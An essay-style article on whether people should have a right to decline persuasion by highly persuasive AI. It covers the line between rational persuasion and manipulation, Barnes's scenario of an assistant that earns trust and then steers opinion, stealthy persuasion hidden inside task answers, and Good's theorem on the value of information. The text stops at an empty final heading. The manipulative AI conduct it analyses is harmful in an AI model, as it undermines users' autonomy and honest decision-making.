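# A right to decline persuasion by highly persuasive AI

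## What it would mean to decline persuasion by AI

The proposed right to decline persuasion by AI would protect people who do not want an AI system to try to change their minds. It would apply both to chatbots that campaigns and companies use to win people over and to general-purpose assistants that people use for everyday tasks. The proposal matters more now than it did a few years ago because AI systems have begun to outperform expert human persuaders in written conversation, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found.

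Suppose a voter is filling in a postal ballot with an AI assistant's help. One item, written in the usual legal prose, would let the local school district borrow money. The voter wants to know what a yes vote would do, where to sign the envelope and when the ballot has to arrive, but does not want to hear a case for voting yes. Even if the case is excellent, they would rather decide some other way, perhaps by talking to a neighbour who teaches at the school. Whether they can get the information without the persuasion depends on what exactly they are refusing and what sort of right they have to refuse it.

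### Persuasion, rational and otherwise

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, which the person can inspect and reject, while manipulation misleads people or exploits weaknesses in how they decide.

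One set of tests distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation in AI output. Both are likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Output is rationally persuasive if it does this with facts, reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, *and* does so in a way likely to damage the person's decision-making. The last condition concerns autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices that are their own. An assistant that tells a voter the school roof leaks, and links to the surveyor's report, is persuading rationally. If it adds that every other parent in the street has voted yes, without knowing whether they have, it is manipulating.

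El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence on the benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. Some text also seems to fall between the two definitions. A vivid and accurate story about one freezing classroom relies on a mental shortcut, but it may not harm the voter's judgement. They therefore use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for both kinds and for mixtures of them.

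Their tests for output also leave out intention. This avoids having to settle whether a language model can intend anything, but it makes the tests broad, because a fair summary of the school measure might be likely to convince people too. The word "attempt" narrows the definition by requiring some aim behind the text, such as a campaign's instructions, a company's training target, or a brief to build a case for one side. Even so, an explanation has to put some facts first and leave others out, and no definition will mark exactly where an assistant stops explaining the measure and starts arguing for it.

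A right against manipulation would not protect a voter from persuasion by an AI assistant that used only true and relevant facts. A right to decline persuasion is a much larger demand because it has to cover good arguments as well as bad ones.

### Four things to refuse

People are most familiar with refusing contact, such as calls or messages from a campaign's AI system. This would spare the voter an unwanted call about the school measure, but it wouldn't protect them from persuasion by the assistant, because the voter started that conversation.

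A person might instead refuse profiling, which means using personal data to infer someone's traits or interests, often to target them. Profiling supports personalisation, which is adapting a message to what is known about the individual. In a 2023 paper, the legal scholar Stefano Faraoni borrows the philosopher Daniel Susser's illustration that a cafeteria owner can put the salad in front of the dessert, but a website can rearrange the whole cafeteria for each person who walks in. A voter who refuses profiling may still get an argument, but a generic one. However, an assistant can personalise a good deal without any stored profile by using what the voter typed two minutes ago.

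The voter in the example mainly wants to refuse arguments made inside a service they have chosen to use. Whether they can do so depends partly on whether the persuasion is overt or stealthy. Persuasion is overt when the conversation is openly about changing the person's view, and stealthy when it is included in a conversation about something else without telling the person. The voter can cut short an open pitch for the school measure, but if the pitch is inside the answer about where to sign the envelope, they may never notice it and so may have no chance to refuse it.

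An adviser can recommend a yes vote without giving reasons, and a person may well want the reasons without the recommendation, or the recommendation without the reasons. Refusing all advice would mean losing much of what assistants are for, and a voter about to put their ballot in the wrong envelope would presumably want to be told. But people do not always choose their advisers. A 2017 committee report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians with no power to legislate, discussed "e-coaches", such as fitness bands that nudge the wearer towards healthier habits. It raised the possibility that employers would oblige staff to wear them and use the data to steer how people live. It also discussed how insistent a care robot may be when someone refuses to take their medication.

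A person can easily make one of these refusals without the others. Someone might welcome a call from a campaign but object to a personalised script, or accept any amount of medical advice but want no political messages. A single switch marked "no persuasion" would not record which refusal the person meant.

### Three strengths of right

In its weakest sense, a right to decline persuasion is a freedom to ignore it. A voter has no duty to listen and may close the window. Most people already have this freedom, and it places no duty on anyone else. The Parliamentary Assembly's report gives an example of a government offering no more than this. When Dutch shoppers worried that shops were tracking them through their phones' Wi-Fi, ministers replied that people who minded should turn their phones off. The rapporteur, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, took this to mean that the freedom to track people had taken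 priority over their privacy. A freedom to ignore is even weaker against stealth persuasion, because people cannot ignore what they have not noticed.

A stronger right is a claim that others must not try to persuade the person who holds it. Once the voter has said no, the company behind the assistant has a duty to keep it from arguing, whether or not the voter would have found the argument easy to dismiss. Such a claim can be purely moral, in which case, if the company violates it, the voter has a grievance but possibly no remedy.

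The strongest version of the right adds a legal power to stop the persuasion. The voter's refusal would itself change what the company may lawfully do, and a regulator or court would enforce it with an order or a fine. Only this version requires someone to decide in advance what counts as persuasion, who has to prove that it happened, and how anyone would detect it.

A right to decline that goes beyond the freedom to ignore persuasion needs a default for people who have not stated a choice. Under an opt-out, contact, profiling, argument or advice is allowed until the person refuses; under an opt-in, it is barred until the person agrees. Suppose 1,000 voters use an AI assistant and 800 of them never open the settings page. The assistant may argue with all 800 under an opt-out and with none of them under an opt-in. The default mostly affects these 800, because the other 200 get what they choose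 under either rule.

### How to measure a persuasive effect

How much this matters depends partly on how much AI systems change people's opinions. Researchers usually report this as a persuasive effect, which is the difference in average opinion between people who encountered the persuader and a control group, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

In an invented example, researchers ask 1,000 people to rate their support for the school measure from 0 (total opposition) to 100 (total support). The average is 48. The researchers then randomly assign half of the people to talk with an AI system instructed to argue for the measure, and the other half to talk with it about gardening. When they ask again afterwards, the averages are 56 in the persuasion group and 50 in the gardening group, so the persuasive effect is 56 − 50 = 6 points. The 8-point rise within the persuasion group overstates the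 effect, because the gardening group also rose by 2 points without hearing any argument, perhaps because being asked twice made people think about leaking roofs.

An average change of 6 points could mean that all 500 people moved by 6, or that 50 of them moved by 60 while the rest did not move. If everyone moved by 6, only those who started just below the midpoint would have changed sides. True arguments and well-chosen lies could also produce the same average. And the average describes people who agreed to take part in the conversation, so it may not apply to people who would rather not have it.

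### Where the idea came from

The oldest precursor of a right to decline persuasion is the "right to be let alone", a phrase that the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis borrowed from Judge Cooley in an 1890 article on privacy. They worried about instantaneous photography and intrusive newspapers, so they were mainly concerned with what others could find out and publish about a person, which is a different problem from persuasion.

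Cognitive liberty came closer to a right to decline persuasion. Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire, who coined the term, defined it as each individual's right "to think independently and autonomously" and to use the full power of their mind. They were thinking largely of drugs and brain technology, which they wanted people to be free to use or refuse. The legal theorist Christoph Bublitz later argued for it as a human right that includes both the liberty to change one's own mind and protection against intrusion by others. The protection is the part relevant to persuasion, though it is not obvious that a conversation intrudes on a mind the way a drug does.

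People who worried about advanced AI came to the subject differently. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) doubted that short encounters with an untrusted stranger could change people's important actions, partly because evolution should have weeded out anyone so easily led. Barnes thought the bottleneck was time. Friends and partners shape people's views over years, and no campaign can afford to supply everyone with a friend, but an AI company might. In one of the paper's scenarios, an assistant is so reliable on matters the user can check that the user also trusts it on matters they can't. The voter is in an uncomfortably similar position when the assistant gets the envelope and the deadline right and then gives an opinion about the school.

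Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, 30% for a companion as influential as an opinionated partner, and 15% for a system that could win lasting trust even from people warned about it. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", and they are best read as a sign that Barnes took the possibility seriously. The essay's remedies were mostly technical and institutional: more truthful AI systems, bans or disclaimers for manipulative ones, and filters. Such a filter, now sometimes called a guard assistant, is an AI system that screens messages for a person and blocks or rewrites unwanted persuasion. Barnes wanted people to adopt these tools early, before whoever controlled the persuasive systems could co-opt them. The essay does not propose an individual right to refuse.

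*Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* (Faraoni, 2023) proposes a right to "mental self-determination", drawing on the history of privacy law. New technology prompted Warren and Brandeis to argue for a right to privacy, and in 1983 Germany's constitutional court derived a right to control information about oneself from the principle of self-determination. Existing rights protect holding and expressing a thought, and Faraoni argues that AI calls for protecting the process of forming it too. Hertz, whom Faraoni cites, would reinterpret existing rights instead of creating a new one. The proposed right targets influence that both is hidden and exploits weaknesses in how people decide, so an assistant that argued openly and honestly for the school measure would not infringe the voter's right.

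### Whether anyone has written the right down

No law or treaty appears to explicitly state a right to refuse AI persuasion. Human-rights treaties protect freedom of thought, but none recognises cognitive liberty as a separate right.

The official text closest to a right to decline AI persuasion is the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), a non-binding recommendation. Van Est and Gerritsen's *Human rights in the robot age*, a study by the Dutch Rathenau Instituut for one of the Assembly's committees, had proposed the underlying idea, a right "to not be measured, analysed or coached". The Assembly proposed guidelines on recognising new rights, including the ability to refuse profiling and to refuse "to be manipulated or influenced by a 'coach'". "Influenced" would on its face cover honest advice as well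 as manipulation, but "coach" is narrower. The Assembly had devices like fitness bands in mind, and a campaign's chatbot might not count.

The Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe (2017), which speaks for the member governments, replied that October that it had "noted" the proposals. It pointed to data-protection work already under way but created no new right.

European Union officials have come close to describing a right to decline persuasion. In a passage that Faraoni quotes, they said existing consumer, data-protection and platform law gives people a "free choice not to be subject to profiling or other practices" that might affect their behaviour. This is a generous summary of the combined effect of several laws, and a person could not invoke it as a named right against a chatbot.

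Newer laws in twelve US states regulate companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four themes common to these laws, none of which is a right to refuse persuasion: telling users that they are dealing with an AI, protecting minors, handling crises, and banning false claims to be a licensed professional.

Recent writing outside the law comes closer to addressing the question. *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Kane, 2026) uses informed consent in human-subjects research as a model for what refusing AI in general could mean. An essay from Imagining the Digital Future (January 2026) makes a more specific proposal. It would forbid conversational AI agents to run a closed loop around a user, watching each reaction and adjusting the next move, with the goal of "talking you into" anything the user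 did not explicitly ask for help with. Even on request, it would allow this only in medicine, health and education, and only where the user opts in case by case.

This ban applies to companies, so the voter with the postal ballot would not have to refuse anything. But a voter who asked the assistant to try its hardest to persuade them to support the school measure, adapting to each objection, could not have that, because politics is not on the list of exceptions.

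## Moral arguments for and against a right to refuse persuasion

The voter with the postal ballot would rather not hear the case for the school measure, but people have many preferences that nobody else has a duty to satisfy. A right that goes beyond the freedom to end the conversation needs a reason to think that arguing with an unwilling person wrongs them. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly with parents, doctors and advertisers in mind. An AI system differs from these persuaders because it may be far better at arguing than the person it is talking to and has nothing of its own at stake.

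### Hidden influence

The least controversial argument is about manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), argue roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous people decide for reasons that they recognise and endorse as their own.
2. Manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people decide, without their noticing, so they may act for reasons they have never endorsed or towards ends they have not chosen.
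3. Therefore manipulation harms the people it targets, and anyone who uses it needs a justification.

Manipulation harms people even when the outcome is good. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad to lose it, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. People manipulated for their own good are in much the same position. Susser and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as saving a life when nothing else will work, but expect them to be rare.

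Their examples from advertising show that manipulation has little to do with lying. A doctor's contact details on a health website are ordinary information. But if the doctor is a psychiatrist and the advertisement appears only to people the advertiser suspects are depressed, at the hours when they feel worst, it is manipulative even if every word is true.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for a right not to be manipulated. He defines influence as manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice, whether or not it is hidden. A chatbot that openly begged the voter not to let the children down might therefore count as manipulative. Susser and colleagues, who also think manipulation is wrong, would probably call this a failed attempt at it, because the voter could see what was going on. They also think that putting healthier cafeteria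 food at eye level, a nudge Sunstein has recommended, is plausibly manipulative.

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is intended, a requirement that is difficult to apply to AI. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, drops it because biases in training data can steer users without anyone having planned it. Companies are then not exempt merely because they did not mean to influence anybody. But Cheong's definition covers subtle influence of which the user lacks "full awareness", and since hardly anyone is fully aware of what influences them, it could cover almost all subtle influence.

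An honest argument made in the open escapes all three definitions. Susser and colleagues regard rational persuasion as forthright and almost always acceptable.

Some cases are less clear. A stealthy pitch for the school measure may contain only sound facts, but the voter is less wary because they think they are reading instructions. Susser and colleagues object on similar grounds to advertisements that look like ordinary content. The philosopher Thomas Mitchell argues that campaigns which choose who sees which arguments are also liable to mislead their audiences, even if they use only rational persuasion. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes writers who claim to set out the plain facts but pick the ones that favour their conclusion.

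A right against manipulation could cover much of this, but not an open and fair case for a yes vote.

### Good reasons that nobody asked for

It is natural to think that good reasons cannot wrong anyone, since the listener can always reject them. George Tsai, in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), disagrees. Tsai imagines a father, Peter, whose daughter Claire is deciding between law school and graduate study in philosophy. Peter bombards her with arguments for law school. They may be good arguments, and Claire might be perfectly rational to accept them, but Tsai thinks Peter has still intruded on a decision that was hers to work through. The argument runs:

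1. Respecting people includes leaving them room to reason through their own decisions.
2. Pressing reasons on people at the wrong time or in the wrong way can take some of that room from them, and can convey that the persuader does not trust them to reason well.
3. Therefore giving someone good reasons can be disrespectful, even if it would be rational for them to be convinced.

McKenna adds the case of Craig, whose doctor is keen on a device for his chronic condition. The doctor explains the device's advantages at length but can say little about the cost or inconvenience of living with it, because the doctor doesn't have the condition. The doctor also controls which treatments Craig can get. McKenna thinks the doctor disrespects Craig's autonomy by pushing the device, in much the same way as Peter disrespects Claire's.

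Peter and the doctor both have power over the person they are talking to. An AI assistant usually has no such power, although one provided by an insurer or employer might. Motive is a bigger problem for applying Tsai's argument to AI. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors and patients, summarises Tsai's conditions: the persuader acts from concern and distrust, conveys that the other person cannot reason well enough, and gets in the way of their independent reasoning. A health service might well build a chatbot because it doubted that patients would weigh the evidence properly. But a campaign for the school measure wants yes votes, and need not have any opinion about how well voters reason. Tsai's argument therefore applies more readily to well-meaning persuaders than to mercenary ones, which is awkward because most people presumably want to avoid the mercenary ones.

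The argument also supports a weaker remedy than refusal, which is delay. If Peter's mistake was partly that he started too early, he could have waited until Claire had thought about it. An assistant could likewise hold back its case until the user had formed a first opinion. Bondy (2024) suggests that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, its paternalism lies in interfering with how people inquire, for the sake of their own understanding. That problem seems easier to fix by waiting than it would be if arguing at all were wrong.

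Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, accepts that rational persuasion can be objectionable but explains it differently, saying it is wrong because it is contrary to the person's will. This explanation applies to AI without any assumptions about power or distrust, since an assistant that argues with the voter after the voter has said no is acting against the voter's will. But the explanation is incomplete, because people are often right to give reasons that nobody wants to hear. A stranger who shouts that the bridge ahead has collapsed does the driver no wrong, even if the driver has asked for silence. The fact that persuasion is unwanted seems to be a reason to stop that something more important can outweigh.

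One objection is that persuasion is itself a form of respect. A key premise of *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) is that trying to persuade people is an essential way of recognising their rational agency. It would also be insulting if the assistant gave the voter only the deadline because its makers doubted that voters could handle the arguments. However, this right leaves the choice with the voter, and someone who respects another person's ability to reason should presumably also respect their decision about when to stop discussing something.

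### Independence and the gap in skill

Neither argument so far depends on how good the persuader is. An argument from independence does:

1. Autonomy requires that people's own judgement makes a real difference to what they end up believing.
2. A persuader with far greater skill could lead a person to almost any conclusion, whatever their judgement.
3. Therefore contact with such a persuader threatens autonomy, even if every argument is honest.

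Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom the ideal of autonomy is that "people should make their own lives". Raz thinks this requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. A brilliant but honest arguer takes none of these away. A voter who hears such an arguer still has the same faculties and the same two choices on the ballot, and nobody has forced or tricked them. On Raz's account, a gap in persuasive skill would make manipulation easier but would not itself violate anyone's autonomy.

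T. M. Scanlon's account gives the argument more support. He wants to choose the furniture for his apartment and write his own lectures, even though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do better, because he wants the results to reflect his own taste and judgement. He feels this even more strongly about choosing what career to follow, where to work and how to live. If he is right, people can have good reason to turn down help that would improve the outcome.

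But Scanlon could also ask the decorator for advice, and the apartment would still be his. He values having the choice, so it again matters whether he wanted the help. A school measure also affects other people's children, so Scanlon's reasoning is more convincing for decisions about a person's own life than for votes.

A further objection is that people owe most of what they know to others. McKenna makes this point in *Sophistry on Steroids*, a paper about the ethics of persuasive AI, and adds that rationality concerns how well people respond to evidence, whoever supplied it. Someone who changes their mind about tax after hearing good arguments from a chatbot has not obviously been irrational. Working through an issue alone may produce better understanding, but few people can do that for more than a handful of issues.

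Much depends on why the skilled persuader succeeds. If an AI system could convince the voter only of true things, its success would show that the voter's judgement was working. But if the other side could have hired it to talk the same voter into a no vote, the voter's opinion depends on who hired it. McKenna notes that existing chatbots will argue that eating meat is wrong or that it is fine, depending on what the user requests. That does not mean both arguments would persuade the same person. Experiments measure shifts in average opinion and do not suggest that an AI system can lead a given person to almost any conclusion. Still, the worry is more than theoretical, since people seem to argue back less with AI than with a human persuader.

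*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if AI systems become extremely persuasive without becoming reliably truthful, people will have less warrant for beliefs they form through argument. That might make it rational to ignore the arguments, but whether people have a right to ignore them is a separate question.

### A persuader with nothing to lose

When two people argue, each takes a risk. Either might lose face or come away with a different opinion. Esposito, Entsminger and Tse (2024), writing in the magazine Diplomatic Courier, observe that a persuasive chatbot takes essentially no risk, emotional or physical. A user may get it to concede a point, but they regard this as momentary agreement and not as a change of belief. They raise the problem in order to call for regulation. As an argument for a right to refuse, it would go like this:

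1. People owe one another a hearing because persuasion between them is reciprocal: each is exposed to the other's arguments and has something to lose.
2. An AI system has nothing to lose, and there is little prospect of a lasting change in its position.
3. Therefore people do not owe an AI system a hearing, and may refuse to give it one.

The objection that AI persuasion is not reciprocal also applies to books. An author isn't listening to the reader and may be dead, but nobody thinks this wrongs the reader. Unlike a book, a chatbot can adapt to the reader's objections, but this makes it more like a human conversation, so it can't be what makes a chatbot less reciprocal.

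Having something at stake is not always a virtue in a persuader. McKenna considers the idea that human persuaders have "skin in the game" because they are committed either to the truth of what they say or at least to looking sincere. But people also lie because they have something to gain. A disinterested persuader might be more honest, but the company or campaign behind an AI system usually has plenty to gain.

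Reciprocity can remove the voter's obligation to listen to the assistant, in which case the voter may close the window with a clear conscience. It does not follow that the company has a duty to keep the assistant from arguing in the first place. A claim against being argued with needs another basis, such as the person's refusal.

### A friend, a teacher, a salesman and an AI that is always right

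Suppose the voter has a brilliant friend who knows all about school finance and wins every argument. If the voter calls to ask what the friend thinks, the friend does nothing wrong by making the case, however one-sided the conversation becomes. But if the voter says "not tonight" and the friend carries on, the friend is rude, even though the gap in skill is the same as before.

A doorstep salesman who stays after a clear no is doing something wrong, even if he is so unpersuasive that the resident sees through every line of the pitch and is in no danger of buying anything. A persuader therefore does not need superior skill to wrong someone. This case fits Davis's view that what matters is the person's will.

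A teacher is harder to fit into this view. Pupils do not choose each topic, and a good teacher will make them confront arguments they would rather avoid. Unwanted persuasion is therefore part of the job, but the job also limits it. A chemistry teacher who spent the lesson campaigning for the school measure would be abusing the position, and the abuse would be worse because pupils, unlike adults at a public meeting, are in no position to answer back. The gap in skill does add to the wrong here, though mainly because the teacher also has authority over a captive audience.

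Suppose an AI system is always right and never misleads anyone, and everyone knows this. A voter who asks for its opinion has every reason to listen. If it volunteers a case for yes after the voter has declined one, the voter can't complain that it will mislead them, but they can still complain, as Scanlon might, that they wanted to work it out for themselves. That complaint is real but not very strong, and most people would drop it if the system interrupted to say that they were about to miss the deadline. Real AI systems are sometimes wrong, though, and the voter often can't tell during the conversation when they are.

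The comparison suggests that a persuader's skill matters less to whether unwanted persuasion is wrong than to how much protection people need from it. Shutting the door is enough against the hopeless salesman. If a persuader would win most people over within two minutes, however, stopping may come too late to help much, and an unwilling person needs others to have a duty not to begin. A large gap in skill is therefore a reason to strengthen the freedom to ignore persuasion into a claim that others not attempt it, though the gap does not establish that claim by itself.

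An AI's persuasive skill may also do harm when nobody has refused persuasion. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes decisions gradually shifting from people to an AI system, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that routine reliance on persuasive systems could erode people's ability to judge for themselves. A right to decline would not protect someone who kept asking the always-right AI what to think.

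### What refusal might cost

Opponents of a right to refuse arguments can cite John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty*, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill argued that a person who cannot answer the reasons on the other side has no good grounds for preferring their own opinion, and that an opinion nobody challenges becomes a "dead dogma", which people repeat without being able to explain. If a highly persuasive AI can present the other side better than anyone else, refusing to hear it seems to leave one's opinions untested.

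Mill, however, thought that people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them and defend them in earnest. An AI system that will argue either side on request does not obviously qualify. The voter can also hear the other side from the neighbour who teaches at the school. This reply weakens as AI gets better, because on some questions the neighbour may argue poorly, and a voter who has rebutted a poor argument has not tested their opinion very hard.

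Drawing on Mill, McKenna worries that if people let AI systems argue for them, a society might end up with nobody who could explain why its important beliefs were true. McKenna is ambivalent about this concern, because it is hard to explain step by step why having the technology would make people stop thinking. Still, the concern means that a follower of Mill could have reasons both to seek out an AI system's arguments and to avoid depending on them.

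Mill also thought people were free to argue with someone who had not asked for it. As Cholbi (2016) notes, he ruled out compulsion and control as ways to move others for their own good, but allowed "remonstrating", "reasoning", "persuading" and "entreating". This is a fair objection to any rule that would require permission before persuasion begins. It has less force against a rule that lets people end the discussion, since permission to entreat someone does not obviously include permission to continue until they are persuaded.

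In a democracy, people may have a duty to hear one another out. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that mutual respect requires people to engage constructively with those they disagree with. This duty may apply to the voter, whose decision will affect every family in the district. Even if it is owed only to people, the chatbot may be working for three parents who could never knock on every door, so refusing it would also mean refusing them. But the voter could meet a reasonable duty to those parents by reading their leaflet or listening to them at a meeting. It is hard to see why the duty would require an open-ended conversation with a system designed to persuade.

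Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, challenges the idea that respect always favours persuasion. He assumes that people keep many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, and take pride in them as signs of their own good judgement. Suppose a voter opposes school borrowing mainly because their whole family does. A persuader who ignores this is insensitive, one who brings it up is uncivil, and one who uses it without mentioning it is manipulative. Marshall admits that the psychology behind the argument is open to some doubt, and he favours persuasion overall, since a good enough cause can outweigh the disrespect. But he thinks that fully informed, rational consent can remove the disrespect altogether. If so, there is a moral case for asking people before trying to change their political opinions, which is closer to an opt-in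 than an opt-out.

False beliefs also harm people who do not hold them. McKenna imagines a vaccine that protects the public only if more than 95% of people take it. In a town of 10,000, 500 refusals would be enough to prevent this. If an AI system could change the minds of some of those 500, a right not to hear it would harm people, including some who never exercised the right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a broader version of this problem, in which AI might uncover radical new truths about the world but people might not take them seriously because they had become stubborn about AI persuasion.

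This seems to be the most serious drawback of refusal, and no reply entirely removes it. The right could have an exception for serious harm to others, but someone would have to decide which causes qualified. McKenna expects that people who doubt the vaccine would dispute any such decision and grow more suspicious of the technology. Continuing to persuade people after they refuse could also backfire. McKenna argues that when science communicators withhold uncertainties to get a message accepted, they can feed the distrust that makes people reject it. That argument is about honesty, but an official chatbot that ignored refusals might well have a similar effect. People who refuse AI persuasion can still get vaccine information from a nurse, although few nurses have time to spend an hour with each of the 500.

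A right to refuse could also disadvantage people who like being argued with. One person's refusal need not affect anyone else's conversation, but a company might find it cheaper to stop its assistant arguing with anybody than to keep track of who has refused what. Xu and colleagues make a similar objection to removing empathic language from all AI systems. They argue that this would take away something that helps isolated people in order to prevent harms that arise only in particular relationships, and that some users would move to less regulated systems. An opt-in has a milder version of this problem, since some people who would have enjoyed an argument will never find the setting, though they can still ask the assistant to argue with them. People who do not want persuasion may be unable to refuse it if they don't know it is happening, so it seems fairer to leave the small burden of asking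 to those who want it.

### Who supplies the arguments

McKenna's main worry is that a few AI companies could tilt public debate towards their own conclusions, even with good intentions and without lying. Individual refusal would do little to prevent this. People need a good range of arguments on different sides of an issue, and they depend on others to produce them. McKenna calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments". Humans take time to think of arguments and publish them, which limits how much any one group can contribute. An AI system can generate huge numbers of arguments in minutes, and only a handful of companies have the money and infrastructure to build the leading systems.

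McKenna wrote when the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people, and doubted that it would ever be much more persuasive. Experiments have since found that AI systems outperform expert human persuaders in text. This adds to McKenna's concern, which was about the quantity of AI persuasion and who owns the systems, and did not depend on AI being more persuasive than people.

Suppose that 1,000 people vote on the school measure and that, without any AI persuasion, it would fail by 515 votes to 485. A company's AI assistant argues for the measure. Two hundred people refuse to hear it, and it changes the votes of 40 of the other 800 from no to yes. The measure now passes by 525 to 475. The 200 people who refused avoided being persuaded by the assistant directly, but they still have to live with the result. They may also hear its arguments indirectly, from a neighbour whose opinion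 they sought because she is human but who got that opinion from the assistant.

If enough people refused persuasion, the assistant's audience would shrink, and requiring people to opt in would shrink it further. But this would limit the power of whoever controls the assistant only as a side effect, and only while most people left the setting alone. Limiting that power directly would take a different kind of rule, such as requiring assistants to present several sides of a contested question or preventing a few companies from controlling most of the supply. Neither rule would let the voter refuse persuasion.

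## When refusing to hear an argument is rational

The moral arguments don't settle whether refusing is sensible. A voter who declines to hear an AI system's case for the school measure gives up information that might have led to a better vote. A well-known theorem in decision theory suggests that nobody should turn down information that takes no money, time or effort to get.

### Why free information should never hurt

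In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer asked why everyone betting on a horse would rather judge its chances from many facts than from just one of them, such as that the champion jockey will ride it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reconstructs Good's proof and traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

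Good showed that if information costs nothing, someone who hears it before deciding can expect to do at least as well as someone who decides straight away. He assumed that people choose whatever has the highest expected payoff and that they update correctly. Updating correctly means that their probability for a claim after learning some evidence equals the probability they previously gave the claim on the supposition of that evidence. If E stands for each thing they might learn and f for each available action, then:

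Σ P(E) × max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f)

The left side is the expected payoff of learning first and then taking the best action, and the right side is the expected payoff of taking the best action now. The left side can't be smaller because learning something leaves all the old options open. A voter who was going to vote no can hear the evidence and still vote no. If something they might hear would make yes the better choice, being able to switch raises their expected payoff. The evidence might mislead them, but they can't expect to lose by listening.

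The theorem applies even when the speaker may be lying. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth imagines a charming stranger at a racetrack who offers an opinion on which horse will win. The bettor learns only that the stranger said it, and a bettor who knows how often such strangers lie can allow for that.

### How a better persuader can be worth less

Suppose an AI system argues to a voter that repairing the school roof now will cost less than waiting. The voter initially thinks there is a 40% chance this is true. For simplicity, suppose their vote decides the matter. Voting yes is worth +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, and voting no is worth 0. Before hearing the argument, the voter should vote no, because voting yes has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

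An ordinary persuader makes a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 400 are true and 600 are false, so the voter hears a convincing case for 320 true claims and 120 false ones. Voting yes each time gains 320 and loses 120, so listening is worth +0.20 per claim. A convincing case raises the probability that the claim is true from 40% to about 73%.

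A far stronger persuader produces a convincing case 99% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. The voter now hears convincing cases for 396 true claims and 540 false ones, so a convincing case raises the probability that a claim is true only to about 42%. A voter who allows for this should still vote no, and gains nothing from listening. A voter who trusts convincing cases as much as before votes yes 936 times and loses an average of 0.144 per claim, compared with 0 for refusing to listen.

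But suppose the strong persuader convinces the voter only 2% of the time when the claim is false. Then the voter hears convincing cases for 396 true claims and 12 false ones. Listening is worth +0.384, nearly twice as much as with the ordinary persuader, and a voter who refuses to listen loses that benefit.

Whether to listen to a system therefore depends on more than how persuasive it is. With this starting probability and these payoffs, a convincing case is worth acting on only if the persuader succeeds with false claims less than two-thirds as often as with true ones. This is consistent with Good, because the voter who loses 0.144 updates incorrectly, and the voter who allows for the persuader's skill never does worse than the one who refuses to listen.

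### Doubting one's own judgement

Good's proof assumes that people will update correctly and, as Neth points out, that they are certain of this in advance. Few people have good reason to be that certain.

In Neth's example, someone will flip a fair coin twice, and Ann may look at the first flip before deciding whether to bet on the second. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2. If she reasons properly, looking is useless but harmless, since the first flip has no effect on the second. But Ann thinks she might commit the gambler's fallacy and, after seeing heads, become 90% confident of tails. She would then take a bet that loses 50 cents on average. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of making this mistake, looking costs her an expected five cents, so she should not look.

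It is enough that Ann's friends have all made this mistake and that she thinks she is like them, even if she has never made it herself. The voter facing the strong persuader is in the same position. If they think there is a 10% chance that they will trust a convincing case too much, listening brings an expected loss of 0.0144 and no offsetting benefit.

Refusing can make sense even when the information is useful. In a second version, the coin has an unknown bias, so the first flip is evidence about the second. Ann gains a third of a dollar on average if she responds sensibly and loses $2 if she overreacts with a reckless bet. She should refuse to look if she thinks her chance of overreacting is more than one in seven.

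Neth proves that anyone with any doubt about their own updating could face at least one decision in which free information is worth less than nothing, but not that they will face many. The proof also assumes that people's mistakes have no systematic connection with which option is best, so it would not cover a persuader that made people overconfident only about true claims. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that Good's theorem also does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a voter who can say only that the roof claim has between a 20% and 60% chance of being true.

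Neth applies the argument to manipulation. Even if everything in a social media feed is accurate, companies choose what it shows in order to influence people. People may reasonably doubt that they will give this information the right weight, so it can be rational for them not to look. Similarly, a voter who isn't sure of discounting a strong persuader correctly is safer not starting the conversation, though one who is sure loses nothing by listening.

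### A persuader who chooses the evidence

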